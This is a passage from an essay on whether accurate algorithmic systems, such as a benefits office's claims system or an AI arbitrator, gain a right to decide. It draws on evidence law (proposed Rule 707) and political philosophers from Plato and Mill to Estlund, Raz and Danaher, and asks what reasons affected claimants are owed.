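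The worry about correlations is practical. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because the hospitals treated these patients as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients who most needed treatment. A doctor who knows what asthma does to the lungs would see the problem at once.

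A reliabilist would say that validated performance is enough. Reliabilism, which Goldman did the most to develop, is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if nobody knows how the process works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it plainly worked. By the same reasoning, a doctor may believe a scan-reading system that has done well in good trials, even if nobody can explain its answers.

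The asthma case is consistent with this, because the model was tested on the wrong question. It predicted deaths among patients who had received the usual care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen to patients who were sent home. A trial of that question would have exposed the fault, but patients would probably have died in it. So the reliabilist is right about questions that a test has covered, but causal knowledge is most valuable for untested questions, which doctors face constantly and any benefits office faces after its rules change.

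### What an expert can do that an instrument can't

If the reliabilist is right, a claimant may have good reason to believe a system that isn't an expert, just as she has good reason to believe her bathroom scales. But an office that replaces an expert with an instrument loses someone who can be questioned, who can say where her competence ends, and who can answer for her mistakes.

A system can have some of these abilities and lack others. A language model can answer questions, but the reasons it gives may not match the process that produced its answer. An office can measure how well a system identifies the limits of its competence. Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 claims a confidence score, and 40 of its 80 mistakes are among the 100 claims with the lowest scores. If the office passes those 100 to caseworkers, the system is right about 860 of the remaining 900, or 95.6%. Total mistakes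 fall if the caseworkers get more than 60 of the 100 right. If the system were equally confident about every claim, the office could not use the scores to choose which claims to pass on.

Improving the software does not make a system able to answer for its mistakes. If it wrongly refuses a claim, the vendor can pay compensation and a manager can apologise, but neither may be able to explain the refusal. A human expert who gets a case wrong can usually both apologise and explain her reasoning.

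### Proposed Rule 707

American evidence law has had to deal with these differences. Rule 702, which sets the standard for expert witnesses in US federal courts, applies when an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. A party with a doubtful method could thus avoid scrutiny by not calling an expert.

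The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Anyone offering AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it would have to show that the output will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the facts of the case. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the version the committee published in 2025 excluded simple instruments such as thermometers and scales. It also gives the committee's example of evidence the rule would cover, an AI diagnostic report used in a malpractice case to show that a doctor missed something.

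Although the rule would govern evidence at trial, not decisions in a benefits office, its criteria are useful for checking the office's claims. A study showing 92% accuracy helps to establish that the method is reliable, but it doesn't show that the office applied it reliably to a claimant whose file contains another person's payslip.

The draft has courts ask what would happen if a person had said the same thing, so they don't have to decide whether AI is an expert. This approach is close to Bell's proposal. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule because AI output often functions like expert testimony. A submission in the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected, much as Boisseau might, that readers shouldn't have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and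 algorithms. The committee is wary of separate standards because the same output would then be subject to different rules depending on whether an expert presented it.

Other objections were more practical. According to Proskauer, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the need for a new rule was speculative. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would catch routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Some commentators expected the cost of technical experts to favour rich litigants. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

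As of late 2026, Rule 707 is a draft with no legal force. In May 2026 the committee narrowed it from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence and added a duty to notify the other side, then decided not to publish the new version for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. It met in Boston on 15 October, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

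The May draft is still useful on unexplained systems. Normally the party offering the output would have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. Under the accompanying note, if nobody can explain the process, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown it to be reliable. But the party could overcome this with expert testimony describing the training and validation studies showing a low error rate. The reliabilist reply therefore succeeds only if the party can prove the system's performance. The note's questions are whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether the result can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access.

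The committee worries about cross-examination even when a system has been well validated. A lawyer can question a human expert about an assumption in front of the jury. A lawyer challenging AI output can present contrary data, call an expert or point out that the system has contradicted itself, but the committee accepts that this may be harder. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors that such evidence can be wrong, and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

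## Deciding whether better judgment gives a right to decide

A claimant can believe everything the benefits office reports about its system and still ask what gives it the right to decide. Her question is about premise 3, which moves from "the system judges better" to "the system, or whoever runs it, may decide". Long before software, philosophers argued over the same move when discussing whether wise men or university graduates should have power.

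### Plato's navigator and Mill's extra votes

In Book VI of the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. The shipowner is bigger and stronger than anyone else on board, but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They call the one man who understands the stars and the winds a useless stargazer. Any sensible passenger would want that man to steer, and Plato thinks citizens should want philosophers to govern for the same reason.

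The comparison works for questions about how to get somewhere. A navigator knows the course to Corinth but has no special knowledge of whether the passengers should go there. A benefits system may be the most accurate way to identify who is under the income limit, but that doesn't qualify it to decide whether the limit is too low. Plato's ship also has an owner, and if the navigator took the helm from him by force, it would be mutiny despite the navigator's greater skill.

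John Stuart Mill proposed a milder scheme in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Nearly every adult would have a vote, but people with more education or more demanding work would have two or more. Mill treated occupation as a rough sign of intelligence, so a foreman would have more votes than a labourer. He also wanted examinations through which poor people could earn extra votes, and a limit on extra votes so that the educated could not outvote everybody else combined. In Britain, graduates of certain universities had a second vote until Parliament abolished it in 1948.

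Mill thought that the wiser of two people has a claim to more weight, but he acknowledged that "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is", in a sentence that *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2008) uses as an epigraph. Being a foreman is poor evidence of wisdom about taxes. The benefits office is much better placed to tell who judges better, because it can give the same 1,000 claims to the system and the caseworkers and count the mistakes each makes. If the only objection to rule by the wise were that nobody could identify them, a good test would answer it.

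### Being right and being in charge

Estlund thinks that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones they are. But to anyone who claims power on that basis, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon knows far more than her patient about his appendix, but she is allowed to operate on him mainly because he has agreed to it. Most people have never agreed to their government's power over them, so that power needs some other basis.

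Estlund looks for that basis in what people can accept. Suppose that one religion is true. If knowing the truth were enough to give its believers authority, they could rule over everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that the believers know it. Estlund thinks that this doubt blocks the claim to rule, even though the doubters are mistaken. He requires a justification to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which include many false ones but exclude crazy and vicious ones. If everyone had a veto, a racist could block a law on racial equality.

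A tested system can meet this requirement more easily than a church can. No test of religious truth would satisfy both sides, but people who disagree about a benefits system can agree to check its decisions against a set of thoroughly investigated claims. It is reasonable to distrust a study that the office carried out itself, but that doubt becomes harder to defend if independent evaluators repeat the study and an organisation of claimants checks the files. For some tasks, such as adding up twelve payslips, hardly anyone has a qualified objection to using a computer instead of a person.

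The difficulty arises again when people can accept every figure and still disagree about which system is better. Suppose a vendor offers the office two systems to choose from.

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 20 | 92% |
| System B | 20 | 80 | 90% |

System A is more accurate, but switching from A to B would avoid 40 wrongful refusals of claims and add 60 wrongful payments. B is therefore better for anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. A taxpayer might put the ratio below 1.5 and a single mother might put it above, and both could be reasonable. If the office says that A should decide because it judges better, it has already assumed that the taxpayer is right about the ratio.

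Estlund also worries about schemes like Mill's. Education may well improve people's political judgment, but graduates may also be richer or whiter than other people, and may have biases that cancel the advantage. A government could correct for the traits it knows about by adjusting the number of votes, but graduates may also have biases that nobody has identified. On Estlund's view, people can refuse to be ruled by graduates if they reasonably suspect such biases, even without proof.

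An office can investigate this suspicion about a system in a way that nobody can with voters. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claimants filled in the form in their second language, and the system decided 78 of their claims correctly and 842 of the other 900. Its overall accuracy is still 92%. But if caseworkers are right about 85% of claims in both groups, they would get 15 of the second-language claims wrong, while the system gets 22 wrong. The system is therefore less accurate than caseworkers for those claimants, and the office can find this out by sorting results it already has.

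But it can do this only for traits that it records. The check would also miss any bias that the system shares with the answer key, such as a tendency to disbelieve people with poor English. Estlund's worry therefore still applies to a measured system, but much of it now concerns the people who designed the test. Outsiders can at least look for bias in the test by rechecking a sample of files.

A defender of the system can reasonably reply that Estlund is arguing about who should make the laws, where the alternative to expert rule is an equal vote for everyone. Nobody votes on whether a particular woman gets her housing money. If the system doesn't decide her claim, a caseworker will, and the office hired the caseworker for competence without asking her. An objection to rule by experts therefore gives no reason to prefer the caseworker to the system, since neither was elected. But the caseworker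 is appointed under a statute, so the office has to show that the statute lets it use the system in the caseworker's place.

Estlund also thinks accuracy matters, and that democracy gets part of its authority from making better decisions than a coin toss would. If only fairness mattered, he points out, a country could replace its elections with coin tosses, because everyone would be equally unable to affect the outcome. An office that tossed a coin for each claim would also treat claimants equally, but it would get about 500 of the 1,000 claims wrong, and nobody would think it had a right to enforce the results.

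### Raz's service conception

The best philosophical case for premise 3 comes from Joseph Raz. Linda Zagzebski borrowed her track-record argument for belief from him. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that authorities exist to serve the people under them, a view he calls the service conception. Someone normally has authority over me if I would do what I have reason to do more successfully by following their directives than by working it out for myself. If I want to cook a Chinese meal and John is an expert on Chinese cooking, I should do as John says. On this view, better judgment is most of what gives someone authority, and not merely evidence that they would use it well.

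The conception fits the caseworkers well. They have a duty to decide claims correctly, and if they can't tell when the system is wrong, they will fulfil that duty more often by following it. It also fits claimants better than one might expect. Presumably all 1,000 claimants think they qualify, and 840 are right. If they all accepted the system's verdict instead, 920 would be right. Suppose the office orders a woman to repay £600 that it says it overpaid her. She has reason to return the money if she was never entitled to it, and otherwise to keep it. If the system can judge that better than she can, Raz's test gives her a reason to pay, even though she never consented.

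One of several limits Raz places on this conception is that authority varies from person to person and subject to subject. A pharmacologist who knows more about drug safety than the government does might not be bound by its authority on that subject. By the same reasoning, the system may have authority over a claimant who is confused about the savings rules but none over one who knows that the payslip on her file is someone else's.

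Raz also distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal part, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a little. Another total may be off by thousands, but no one can tell without redoing the sum. Raz allows that an authority's directives might bind people despite a great mistake but not despite a clear one, since people can spot a clear mistake without repeating the authority's work. The wrong name on a payslip is a clear mistake in this sense.

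The most important limit is Raz's independence condition, which says that an authority is legitimate only on matters where it is better to decide correctly than to decide for oneself. A matchmaking system might choose better husbands than women choose for themselves, but it would have no right to choose them, because choosing one's own husband matters more than having the best one available. The same is probably true of choosing a career. If the benefits office used a system to tell claimants which occupation to train for, and stopped their benefits if they chose another, the office would need to answer this objection even if the system's choices led to higher wages.

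Raz's condition gives much less protection to a claimant whose money the office has refused, because hardly anyone thinks it valuable for people to decide for themselves whether they are entitled to public money. It may protect a political community better. A country could reasonably want to decide for itself how bad a wrongful refusal is, even if a panel of economists would judge this more wisely. Raz wrote the condition for individuals, so applying it to a country would extend it, but the reason behind it seems to be the same.

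Stone and Mittelstadt give examples that challenge views of this kind. Suppose you invest brilliantly and your friend wastes his money. You would manage his finances better than he does, but you have no right to manage them. Raz can explain this with the independence condition, since running one's own life includes making one's own mistakes with money. The condition is less helpful with another of their examples, a talent for picking the fastest queue in a supermarket. Few shoppers care about choosing a queue for themselves, so the condition gives little reason to leave the choice to them, yet your talent doesn't entitle you to choose a stranger's queue.

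A follower of Raz could reply that the stranger has a good reason to take your advice, but that taking hold of her trolley needs a separate justification. That seems right, but it weakens the case for premise 3, because the office withholds money and enforces repayment rather than just giving advice. The service conception explains well when people should follow a more accurate system, but it is less able to explain who may force them to do so.

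The argument also needs adjusting for other kinds of decision. A bank's credit score may predict defaults very well, but the bank uses it to protect its own money, not to help applicants act on their own reasons. Any right the bank has to refuse a loan comes from people's general freedom to choose, within the law, whom they lend to. The bank would have much the same right with a less accurate score.

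### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) makes the best-known argument that automation endangers legitimacy. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape and limit what people in the system can do. Such a system does not require machines to seize power, and officials may still sign every letter.

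Danaher begins by reconstructing the argument for rule by the knowledgeable, which Estlund set out in order to resist it:

- A. There are right answers, independent of any procedure, against which people should judge public decisions.
- B. In every society, some people are better than others at finding these answers.
- C. If so, decision procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power.
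- D. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when power belongs to an elite with better judgment.

An office can put its system in the elite's place. The argument doesn't require the elite to be wise about everything, as Danaher notes, so a system that is better at one kind of decision will do. Danaher's own argument runs the other way:

- E. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
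- F. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for people to do either.
- G. Therefore, this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher supports E with the view that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. Someone who cared only about results would have to approve of treating witnesses cruelly if that made verdicts more accurate, and someone who cared only about procedure could approve of a respectful hearing that was certain to end badly. Anyone who accepts Danaher's view will reject C, because a worse procedure can produce better answers.

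To illustrate F, Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so books may sit beside kitchen appliances. This is more efficient than a human filing system, but workers can't find anything until the algorithm plots a route for them. They know the purpose of the arrangement but can't follow it. Danaher thinks public decisions could become similarly hard to follow. When those decisions are coercive, he thinks people should be able to examine and criticise the factors the system uses, not just have a general idea of its purpose.

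A defender might say that designers should build systems that people can understand. Danaher sees three obstacles to this. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems, programmers often can't tell why a machine-learning system produced a result, and each new algorithm runs on top of many others, so understanding one explains little. These obstacles are real, but they don't affect every system. Anyone can work through the two-factor formula that Dressel and Farid tested against COMPAS, and it is easier to examine than a judge's mind. F is true of only some kinds of automation, and an office can choose another kind, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

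G claims only that there is a threat, and Danaher does not conclude that governments should stop using these systems. Tax agencies with too few staff can use them to catch evasion that deprives schools of money, and a carefully built system may be less biased than the officials it advises. Danaher looks for ways to keep people involved and finds faults in all of them. Only specialists could review a complicated system, so requiring human review might transfer power from the system to the specialists. Personal AI assistants could help people understand decisions, but Danaher expects that people would come to defer to the assistant. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, strong players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often.

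A claimant can now give her refusal letter to a language model and get a clear account of the regulations. This helps with the part of E that concerns understanding the law, but it does little to explain the office's own system if neither she nor the model has access to that system.

A philosopher who replied to Danaher in 2022 argued that E is too strict. On the reply's weaker version, decisions that people can't understand or take part in are less legitimate, other things being equal, but the government may be able to justify them. The reply first makes things harder for governments, though. A town that must consult its residents before changing a law can't claim to have consulted everyone if people can reach the meeting only by helicopter, even though anyone may attend. Similarly, an office may publish its source code, but the only claimants who can read it may be those who could afford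 software training. The people affected by the office's decisions are often the least able to pay for that training.

The reply then compares several versions of a queen who judges criminal cases. A perfect queen would weigh the evidence rationally and explain her real reasons. The actual queen is harsher when she is hungry and can't always tell what moved her. She appoints a sage who never explains anything, and independent auditors find that she is more accurate with the sage's advice. Most people would welcome the appointment. The auditors later discover that the sage alone is more accurate than the two together, so from then on the queen defers to the sage whenever they disagree. The reply argues that if it was right to accept less transparency for more accuracy when she appointed the sage, it is hard to object when she starts deferring.

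This is a strong answer to anyone who compares an opaque system with an imaginary judge, because real judges often misdescribe their own reasons, as the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment seem to have done. But the story takes the queen's right to judge for granted, since she remains the judge throughout and can dismiss the sage at any time. It gives her a good reason to rely on a better adviser, but it doesn't show that the sage would have a right to pass sentence without her permission. The argument also depends heavily on the auditors being honest and independent, which an office can't assume about its vendor.

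Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher's explanation is too simple. In Volkov's view, opacity is wrong only because it leads those who govern to breach their obligations to the public or violate its rights. An algorithmic decision-maker doesn't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to such systems than to human governments, and that critics of algocracy need new grounds for their objection.

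The point is sound for government by an algorithm with nobody behind it. A minister who hides the reasons for a decision wrongs the people she owes them to, but it is odd to accuse a program of breaking a promise to the public. The benefits office, however, has a minister, a director and a vendor under contract, all of whom can have obligations that they don't lose by installing software. For the systems that governments actually use, Volkov's argument is a reason to ask about the people in control instead of the program.

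### Who holds the power

Stone and Mittelstadt ask about those people directly. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish whether the right person holds power, whether that person uses it in the right way, and whether they use it for the right ends. Accuracy, efficiency and, mostly, fairness concern the way someone uses power. A system could be perfectly accurate, efficient and fair without anyone having shown that the person who controls it is entitled to control it.

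Stone and Mittelstadt accept that good results can sometimes justify using power that nobody was entitled to. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but it was right to enforce the law against murder. In a milder case, a benefits office might be right to switch on an unauthorised system if that were the only way to clear a backlog that had left thousands of people unable to pay their rent. Stone and Mittelstadt would say that the claimants still had a complaint, which the good results outweighed but did not remove.

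Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that computational systems are creating new power relations and intensifying old ones. Such power is generally permissible only if it is exercised through a legitimate procedure by a holder with proper authority. Lazar adds a publicity requirement that reasonably competent members of the community be able to tell whether the power meets these standards. This requirement is one reason decisions must be explained, but it also covers facts about the office that no explanation of an individual decision would include. If a vendor chooses the cut-off for refusals and keeps it secret, nobody outside can tell whether the office or the vendor is setting policy.

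*The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* compares algorithmic decisions with privatisation, an older practice that arguably also detaches public decisions from the public. If a council pays a firm to assess disabled people, the firm may end up making the policy, whether its assessors use a machine-learning model or a paper checklist.

Who carries out decisions also matters politically. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and can resist from inside. If a minister told an office's fifty caseworkers to refuse every claim from a region that had voted for the other party, some of them would object, delay or call a newspaper. A minister who controlled an automated system might need only one compliant engineer. Caseworkers can also obstruct lawful policies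 they dislike, and consistency is part of an automated system's appeal. But testing the system on last year's claims would not measure the loss of this protection, because no minister gave such an order last year.

### An arbitrator that both sides must choose

Consent is the simplest way to give somebody a right to decide, and the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator for construction disputes depends on it. The association announced on 3 November 2025 that the service was available (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It handles disputes between two parties who accept a decision based on documents alone, without a hearing. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first award-generating AI tool from a major arbitral institution and reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

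Each side submits its documents, and the system summarises the case. The parties check that the summary states their positions accurately and send any corrections. The system then drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, makes any changes, and signs and issues the award. Akin's *International Arbitration* quotes the association as saying that the human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision".

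The association's case for the service depends mainly on speed and cost, and very little on superior judgment. Akin reports a projection of 30 to 45 days for a typical case, against the usual 60 to 75, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) cites claimed cost savings of 35–45%. The arbitrator's right to decide comes from the parties' agreement. Mayer Brown quotes an association official as saying that "no one can force you to do it". Two builders who want a cheap, quick answer about a leaking roof may choose this arbitrator even if they think a human would be slightly more accurate. If they both refuse, it has no power over them, even if it is proven more accurate than any human.

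Quinn Emanuel reports that the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. This is only weak evidence that people distrust automated judgment, because the service was only a few months old and in many disputes one party owes money and is in no hurry. The association has released a simulator that predicts an outcome from one party's documents without binding anyone, in the hope that people who try it will become less sceptical. It expected to extend the AI arbitrator to other kinds of case later in 2026.

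The agreement may be less free than it looks. Parties can agree after a dispute arises, when each knows what is at stake, or beforehand in a contract. A small roofing firm that signs a large contractor's standard terms may accept the AI arbitrator in clause 47 because it needs the work. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, consent must be informed and voluntary, and it is voluntary only if there is a reasonable alternative. The roofing firm's consent is doubtful on both counts, though no more doubtful than it would be if the clause named a human arbitrator.

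Consent to one judge also doesn't carry over to another. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how much reliance is too much. Suppose two companies choose an arbitrator for her thirty years on building sites, and she signs a draft from a language model after reading it for five minutes. Even if the draft is better than anything she would have written, the companies haven't received the decision they agreed to accept. The American association avoids this problem by telling the parties about the system and asking for their consent first.

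### The claimant who cannot opt out

A benefits claimant has no such choice. The woman who needs her rent paid could decline to claim, but that is not a reasonable alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt describe several ways people become subject to a system involuntarily. There may be only one provider, as in a criminal court, or every provider may use such systems, or the alternative may be too far away or too expensive. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so if legitimacy depended on consent, illegitimate systems would be most common among the people with the least money.

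The office could offer her a caseworker instead of the system. By the figures used earlier, the system wrongly refuses 60 of the 840 good claims, about 7%. Caseworkers who are 85% accurate on good and bad claims alike would wrongly refuse 126, or 15%. An honest claimant with an ordinary claim would therefore do better with the system, and if the office explained this, many people would probably choose it. Someone with a bad claim would do slightly better with a caseworker, because caseworkers would wrongly pay 15% of bad claims and the system 12.5%. This gives the office a reason to hesitate before offering the choice, in addition to the cost of keeping enough caseworkers.

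Even this choice would not be full consent, because she would have to accept one judge or the other to get any money. It would still respect her to a limited extent by giving her some say in who judges her and letting her avoid a system that suits her case badly. For example, a share fisherman could ask for a person if the system had never learned to assess income like his.

If consent can't justify the office's power, another approach is to look for reasons that everyone can accept. Stone and Mittelstadt consider this approach, which they take from John Rawls and is close to Estlund's. They think it works for the basic structure of a society, such as equal political rights, but not for most of the detailed choices in an automated system. Reasonable people will agree that a court shouldn't jail anyone for their religion, but still disagree about how many harmless defendants it may jail to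 prevent one assault. They will disagree in the same way about the choice between systems A and B.

They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. On this view, the problem with power is that some people get to decide for others, and democracy reduces this inequality by giving each citizen equal influence over decisions. It doesn't guarantee fair or accurate results, and it doesn't require voters to understand machine learning. Parliament could decide whether the office may use a system, how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, and who may change the settings, leaving the engineering to engineers. If voters thought the system was refusing too many people, they could elect a government that would change how the two errors are weighted.

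An office that already has the right to decide claims also has a duty to decide them well. If a system would correct 70 mistakes in every 1,000 claims, and the law allows the office to use it, the office needs a good reason to keep using caseworkers instead, much as a hospital would need one to keep an old scanner that misses tumours. The most defensible version of premise 3 is that superior judgment gives a legitimate authority a reason to choose one method over another, though its right to decide must still come from somewhere else.

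The authorisation also has to cover what the system does. Suppose Parliament approves the system when it wrongly refuses 60 people in every 1,000 and wrongly pays 20. A year later the vendor adjusts the cut-off in a routine update, and the system now wrongly refuses 75 and wrongly pays 5. It still makes 80 mistakes, so the office can still advertise 92% accuracy. But it now refuses 230 claims in every 1,000 instead of 200, and 15 more people are denied money they are legally entitled to. The vendor's update has changed the policy without a decision by Parliament or the office.

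## Working out what reasons the affected person is owed

When a claimant asks why the office refused her, it could reply that its system is right 92% of the time. According to premise 4, the office owes her no further reasons. It could also tell her that she earned £1,430 in March and that the limit is £1,300. The 92% is a track-record reason and the figures for March are a case reason, and both can be true of the same refusal.

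The system's track record gives her some reason to believe that she doesn't qualify, but it doesn't answer her question about why. Similarly, a reliable forecaster's prediction of rain gives people a good reason to take an umbrella without explaining why it will rain. Her reason for belief is also weaker than the 92% figure suggests, because only 70% of the system's refusals are correct.

### What she can do with each answer

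| What she may want to do | "The system is right 92% of the time" | "You earned £1,430 in March, and the limit is £1,300" |
|---|---|---|
| Check a fact | She can ask how the office tested the system, but no fact about her is on offer | She can compare £1,430 with her payslip |
| Dispute a rule | She doesn't know which rule the office applied | She can argue that back pay shouldn't count, or that the limit is too low |
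| Change what she does | She can't tell what to change | She can claim again in a month when she earns less |
| Accept the decision | She can, if she trusts the test | She can, once she has checked the figure |

An organisation of claimants could use the track-record reason to ask whether the test included people with irregular pay, and might discover that it didn't. But that takes expertise and months of work, which is too long to help her with the rent due on Friday.

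Case reasons can also be useless if they are vague. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate", which might mean only that they had forgotten to sign a form. A state senator complained that people used to be able to phone their caseworker and find out which paper was missing.

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's power to bind people depends on a case-specific justification that a human judge has written and can defend (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026). De Oliveira thinks that statistical systems can't supply one, however accurate they are overall, because their outputs are correlations. This is right about a bare risk score, but a system that applies an income limit can identify the income and the limit as well as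 a caseworker can. When an office can offer only the system's record, it has often bought the wrong kind of system or written the wrong kind of letter.

### What reasons are for

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes of giving reasons in law. Having to give reasons makes officials decide more carefully. It also helps people challenge decisions, treats them as adults who can understand and criticise what happens to them, and makes them more willing to accept an official's authority. Defenders of reason-giving disagree about which of these benefits matter most.

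The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons*, an article from the 1990s, that giving a reason is a commitment, because a reason is typically broader than the decision it supports. If the office refuses a woman because she earned more than £1,300 in a month, it has stated a rule that covers everyone who earns more than that, and it has some obligation to follow the rule next time. If it paid her neighbour, who earned £1,450, she can demand that it either pay her too or explain how his case differs. A reason based on the system's track record gives her no such argument, since a system that is right 92% of the time might well refuse one of them and pay the other.

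Lawyers often express this as a duty to treat like cases alike. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls that maxim "a largely useless tautology" without a criterion of likeness. A stated reason supplies one, because the two neighbours can see from it which of their many differences the office considers relevant.

An office that has refused people for earning over £1,300 in a month is committed to refusing a woman who exceeds that limit only because two paydays fell in the same month, unless it explains why she is an exception. This is inconvenient if the office wants to decide quickly, but it is also how people find out that the rule is badly drafted.

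A system that has learned from past cases may not follow any rule as simple as the one in its letters. Income might have been the main factor in this woman's refusal, even though the system pays some people who earn more because other factors outweigh their income. The reason in her letter then doesn't constrain how the system decides other cases. The office can still commit itself to that reason by promising to reverse any refusal that doesn't fit it.

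*The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, focuses more on what people can do with reasons. It bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers and to plan one's life around their rules. People need this ability most in institutions that have power over them and that they can't avoid. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* lacks it completely, because he never learns what crime he is accused of. He can't defend himself, and he couldn't have avoided the charge by behaving differently.

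On this account, telling people a fact about their case is sometimes not enough. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most people don't have that kind of help and wouldn't have known what to do with the score. They also need to know why the employer thinks it matters. Similarly, a person claiming benefits can see why the office cares about her income, but if she learns that it refused her because she had moved house three times, she can't contest the decision until she knows what moving house is supposed to show.

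A full account of the individual decision is often unnecessary. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. The system would calculate that he earned $500 every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing, and would send him a bill. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see what was wrong with their own bills without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their files.

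The usual objection is that an explanation simple enough for everyone may be inaccurate, while one accurate enough to be useful may be too hard to follow. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should give people the general rules and the reasons for them, and fund experts who help people use them for free, much as caseworkers used to in Indiana. When the stakes are high and people are entitled to what they are asking for, Vredenburgh would rule out systems that leave them no way of understanding how to meet the rules.

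Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a short summary from a research group both are affiliated with, adds that they find a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their view is persuasive for a film recommendation, and perhaps for a decision by one employer among hundreds. It is much less persuasive for a benefits office, because a claimant can go nowhere else and the office usually has the relevant figures. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that British law already gives people a right to information about some fully automated decisions.

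In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant look at what should happen before anybody writes a letter. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both the evidence an official uses and how the official acts on it. Suppose the woman's employer has written to say that her March pay included two weeks' wages from February, and nobody at the office opens the letter. She has a complaint even if the refusal turns out to be correct. She would have a different complaint if the office had read the letter but also counted her religion against her.

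This explains why opacity can be a problem even for a claimant who never asks for reasons. If the office can't tell what its system relied on, it can't tell whether her claim got proper consideration. The system's error rates are some evidence that it handles her claim better than a tired caseworker would, as a defender might argue. But they don't settle the question, because a system can make few errors overall and still fail to take account of a kind of letter that only a few claimants send.

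### Whether tested accuracy can replace reasons

Doctors can be right to use a treatment that nobody can explain, as they were with aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that this is a good reason not to insist on explainable AI in medicine. Doctors' own judgments can be just as opaque. A doctor who adjusts a dose for an elderly patient with several illnesses may be using a pattern learned from experience that she couldn't put into words. If an opaque system detects more disease than the alternatives, patients may die if a less accurate system is chosen because it can be explained.

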